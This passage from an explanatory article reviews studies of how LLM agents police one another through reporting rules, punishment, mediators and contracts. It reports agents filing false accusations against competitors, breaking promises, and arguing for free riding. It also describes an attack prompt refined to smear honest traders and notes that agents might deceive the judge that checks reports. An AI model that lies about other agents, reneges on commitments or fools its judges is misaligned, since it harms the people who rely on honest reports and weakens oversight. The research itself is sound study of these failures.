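Escalation also penalises honest mistakes heavily. An agent whose first report fails drops to 0.33 and needs six upheld reports to return to its starting value, compared with two under the simple formula. However, it loses only influence and keeps its place in the market, so it can recover, unlike an agent removed after one failed report.

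Ye and Steinhardt tested each rule in 12 settings, with eight runs of each. Their score compares how quickly a rule removes agents that broke a norm with how quickly it removes those that didn't. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher scores are better.

| Simulation and type of non-compliant agent | No check | Checking | Removing failed reporters | Reputation | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
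| Marketing, bad training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, prompt to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, explicit abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, bad training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, prompt to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
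| Chatbots, explicit abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, bad training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, prompt to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, explicit abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Acting on reports without checking them was worse than removing agents at random in five of the settings. Checking improved the score in every setting but one, where it made no difference. It helped least against agents instructed to abuse the system, because they could file another false report after one failed.

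Removing agents whose reports failed the check worked best against frequent liars, who were soon caught. But the same rule produced the lowest score in the table, 0.72, in the chatbot simulation with badly trained agents. Compliant agents sometimes filed inaccurate reports, and the small model that checked reports made mistakes, so the rule removed many compliant agents.

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. They also needed less checking than the simple checking rule in 8 settings. Simple checking did better than escalating penalties in the marketing and chatbot simulations when the hostile agents' prompt told them only to win. Reputation without escalation did far better in the fishing simulation with badly trained agents, where most reports were accurate. An operator that knew its agents well could therefore choose a better rule,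 but one that didn't would be safest with escalating penalties.

All the rules that worked let agents monitor one another but left the judging to a separate judge. The judge remains a weak point, because a clever agent might learn to write posts or reports that deceive it. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test that.

### Do language models pay to punish?

Reporting was free in these simulations, but several researchers have instead let language models pay to punish one another, as people can in public goods games.

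In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a repeated public goods game in which each model could join either a group whose members could pay to sanction one another or a group without sanctions. According to the summary in Ng and Shen's *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional models contributed between 69 and 94 per cent of what they could. Models trained to reason at length before answering contributed between 27 and 63 per cent, and their output often included arguments that free riding was the better strategy. The option of joining a group with sanctions was not enough to make the reasoning models cooperate.

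Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated Herrmann and colleagues' experiment with language models in place of students. The players were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models anyone can download. The table gives average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens. In the last column, a positive number means that the models punished higher contributors more, and a negative number means that they punished them less.

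| Model size (billions of parameters) | No punishment | Punishment | Effect of contributing on punishment received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment lowered contributions among models of every size, but raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens among the people Teo used for comparison. Three of the models mainly punished the top contributors, and only the largest model clearly concentrated its punishment on free riders.

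People who punish high contributors are often taking revenge, but these models were not. The punishment a model received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next, and two of the three models that punished high contributors did so from the first round, before they had received any punishment. The models also didn't contribute more when others could punish them, so the sanctions caused losses and brought no benefit, though a designer worried about feuds might still welcome agents that don't retaliate.

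Teo's study is a working draft about one family of fairly small models, and newer models may well behave differently. The program recorded any answer it could not read as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than the data show.

Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, asked what rules agents would choose for themselves. Six copies of one language model played together, and every ten turns they could propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs, ten each of a public goods game, a trading game and a game of gathering resources on a grid, they never adopted a rule that members should pay to punish one another. In 29 of those runs they adopted penalties for a central authority to apply, such as a 5 per cent deduction for contributing too little. No such authority existed in the simulation, so agents could ignore the penalties.

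The absence of peer punishment across the 30 runs is less striking than it seems, because only the ten public goods runs had a move designed for punishing. The simulation also removed the poorest player every ten rounds, so a player that spent tokens to punish a free rider risked falling behind players that saved theirs. People who are reluctant to punish might be making the same calculation.

Niranjani and colleagues compared these rules with rules found by an automated search that tested many candidates. For the public goods game, the search produced an instruction to contribute all ten tokens every round and to spend one token on punishing a player that had not. On a score combining earnings, survival and conflict, groups with the searched rules reached 0.47, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own and 0.34 for groups with no rules.

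Punishment may not have caused the improvement. The conflict score was zero in every public goods run, and one of the study's two definitions of conflict is tokens spent on punishment. If that definition applies, no agent punished another, and the improvement came from telling the agents to contribute or from the threat of punishment. The searched rules were also inflexible. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that each contributed token was worth only three-quarters of a token to the group, agents with these rules kept contributing and did worse than agents with no rules.

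### Mediators and contracts compared with reputation

Cooperation doesn't have to rely on punishment after the fact. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four alternatives across four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. They used six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and instructed each to maximise its own points:

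- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and can see what the others did in the last three.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record.
- **Mediation.** A player can let a mediator choose its move. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do, which can depend on who else has delegated.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, and the game then transfers the money automatically.

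The players themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the dataset trade, a sensible mediator would perform for both parties if both delegated and default for a party that delegated alone. A party that delegates then gets 2 if the other does too, and otherwise does at least as well as if it had defaulted. Such a mediator provides the binding conditional commitment that parties to a Prisoner's Dilemma lack. A suitable contract might make any party that defaults pay 2 to the other. A party that defaulted on a performing partner would then get 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from performing. A party that performed while the other defaulted would get −1 + 2 = 1 instead of −1.

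In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Average of all six models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not applicable |
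| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 0.23 | not applicable |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, given a high enough chance of further rounds and enough information, so the differences between them reflect how the models behaved. Under repetition, the wronged party enforces cooperation by withholding its own, while under reputation the community does the enforcing. Theory suggests that the community's threat becomes more valuable when agents seldom meet the same partner, but these models made poor use of it. They defected at least 80 per cent of the time against partners that had just defected, but they were also less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation brought little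 benefit. Extra information about a partner's past partners, which could have shown whether an earlier defection was a justified punishment, made matters slightly worse.

Mediators and contracts may have succeeded partly because enforcement was perfect. Once players had delegated to a mediator or signed a contract, the program always carried out the agreed moves and payments. The results support letting agents write the terms and having something else execute them, if a machine can detect what each agent did.

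### A market with thieves

Ng and Shen tested a similar set of arrangements in a more complicated setting. They placed 18 copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 in a market with three goods. Each agent could produce one good but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it or take the goods and give nothing in return. Ng and Shen added four hostile agents that always stole after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings.

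| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no thieves | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links to bad partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 852 |
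| Costly punishment | 189 | 685 |

The market with costly punishment, where agents could spend 1 to make another lose 3, came last. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving the cost of punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, this market should have done as well as the one with only messages, but it earned 40 per cent less even before the first thief arrived. The agents may have wasted resources on punishing one another, or the extra option may have distracted them from trading.

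The complaints procedure also did badly, although a justified complaint should have been worthwhile. The complainant paid a fee of 1, received 3 if the adjudicator found in its favour, and was fined a further 2 if the complaint was invalid. Ng and Shen suggest that the fee and the possible fine deterred agents from complaining. In theory, similar charges discourage false claims but not true ones, so the agents may have misjudged their chances or overlooked the procedure.

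Contracts did best in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, where agents faced a single decision, but here they did slightly worse than no formal arrangement. They were apparently too slow for a busy market, because each took several steps to propose, sign and carry out. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages. They also broke 21 per cent of the contracts that fell due, even though they lost 6 for each breach.

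Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences in the table mean little. In a later run of the market with a mediator, they replaced the simple thieves with hostile language models, and honest agents earned 14 per cent more. Ng and Shen think that the clumsy attackers supplied extra trade, but ordinary variation between runs could also be that large. Chance is a less likely explanation for the large gap between the mediator and costly punishment.

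After five revisions of the hostile prompt, Ng and Shen found an attack that reduced honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent. Trades between honest agents in rounds 51 to 100 fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The attackers cited real trades from the public record and added claims about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. An honest agent could verify that a trade had happened but not why. A reputation formula that counts upheld and rejected reports would not stop this kind of accusation, because nobody can uphold or reject it.

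### Contracts in code and in words

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, and each had chips of only one colour. They could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. Across six models, players broke 32 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, so the need for enforcement depends heavily on the model.

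Before the game, players could also negotiate a contract that stated who would supply the chips for which squares. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into a form that a program could enforce by transferring chips automatically, and a player that could not supply a chip it owed scored zero. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary words, and a language model read the whole negotiation before every move to decide whether the contract covered that move.

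Contracts in code raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79 per cent of the time with contracts in code, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with contracts in words. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, and neither usually covered enough to finish the game. But players with a contract in words were more likely to assume that it covered everything, and they made fewer of the additional deals they needed.

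On other boards, only one player could finish alone. Contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and had no significant effect on the stronger player's. This is encouraging for small parties, because an automatic contract doesn't depend on their ability to retaliate. It may also mean that the stronger models failed to exploit their position, because when contracts instead divided the final points, 39 per cent of these boards ended with only one player receiving anything from the other. Wyse and colleagues mostly ran each board once per model, and a model always negotiated with a copy of itself.

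### Game points and real instructions

The agents in these experiments earned points that had no value outside the prompt. Telling agents to maximise points makes their incentives clear to a researcher, but it doesn't show that an agent acting for a company would pursue the company's profit in the same way. Payoffs alone didn't determine behaviour in the fishing simulation either. Badly trained agents mostly told the truth about other fishers, while agents with a hostile prompt mostly did not, even though both faced the same payoffs.

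Ye and Steinhardt also made half of each population non-compliant. Their results can show which reporting rules withstand dishonest agents, but not how many such agents a real marketplace would attract. Prompting an agent to be hostile also cannot show how an agent would become hostile. The badly trained models are more informative about this, because nobody had told them to lie about their competitors.

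Familiarity with the games is another problem. Tewolde and colleagues' models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because their training data included so much about it. An agent that recognises a textbook problem may give the textbook answer but behave differently in a less familiar dispute, such as one over missing rows in a dataset. Several of the experiments also used copies of a single model, which may understand one another better than agents from rival companies would.

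Agents in real use also have instructions about other agents. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude may be courteous to other agents but need not obey them, and it can treat them with suspicion if they act in bad faith. It should not help other AI systems, including copies of itself, to escape human oversight, and it should report such behaviour to the people it works for even if they haven't asked.

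This allows Claude to withhold cooperation and requires it to report dangerous conduct it notices, but leaves people to judge the report and impose any sanction. The duty to report would not cover an ordinary commercial breach, such as an empty archive. Whoever receives the reports will still need to check them, because a malicious agent could make the same accusation against an honest one.
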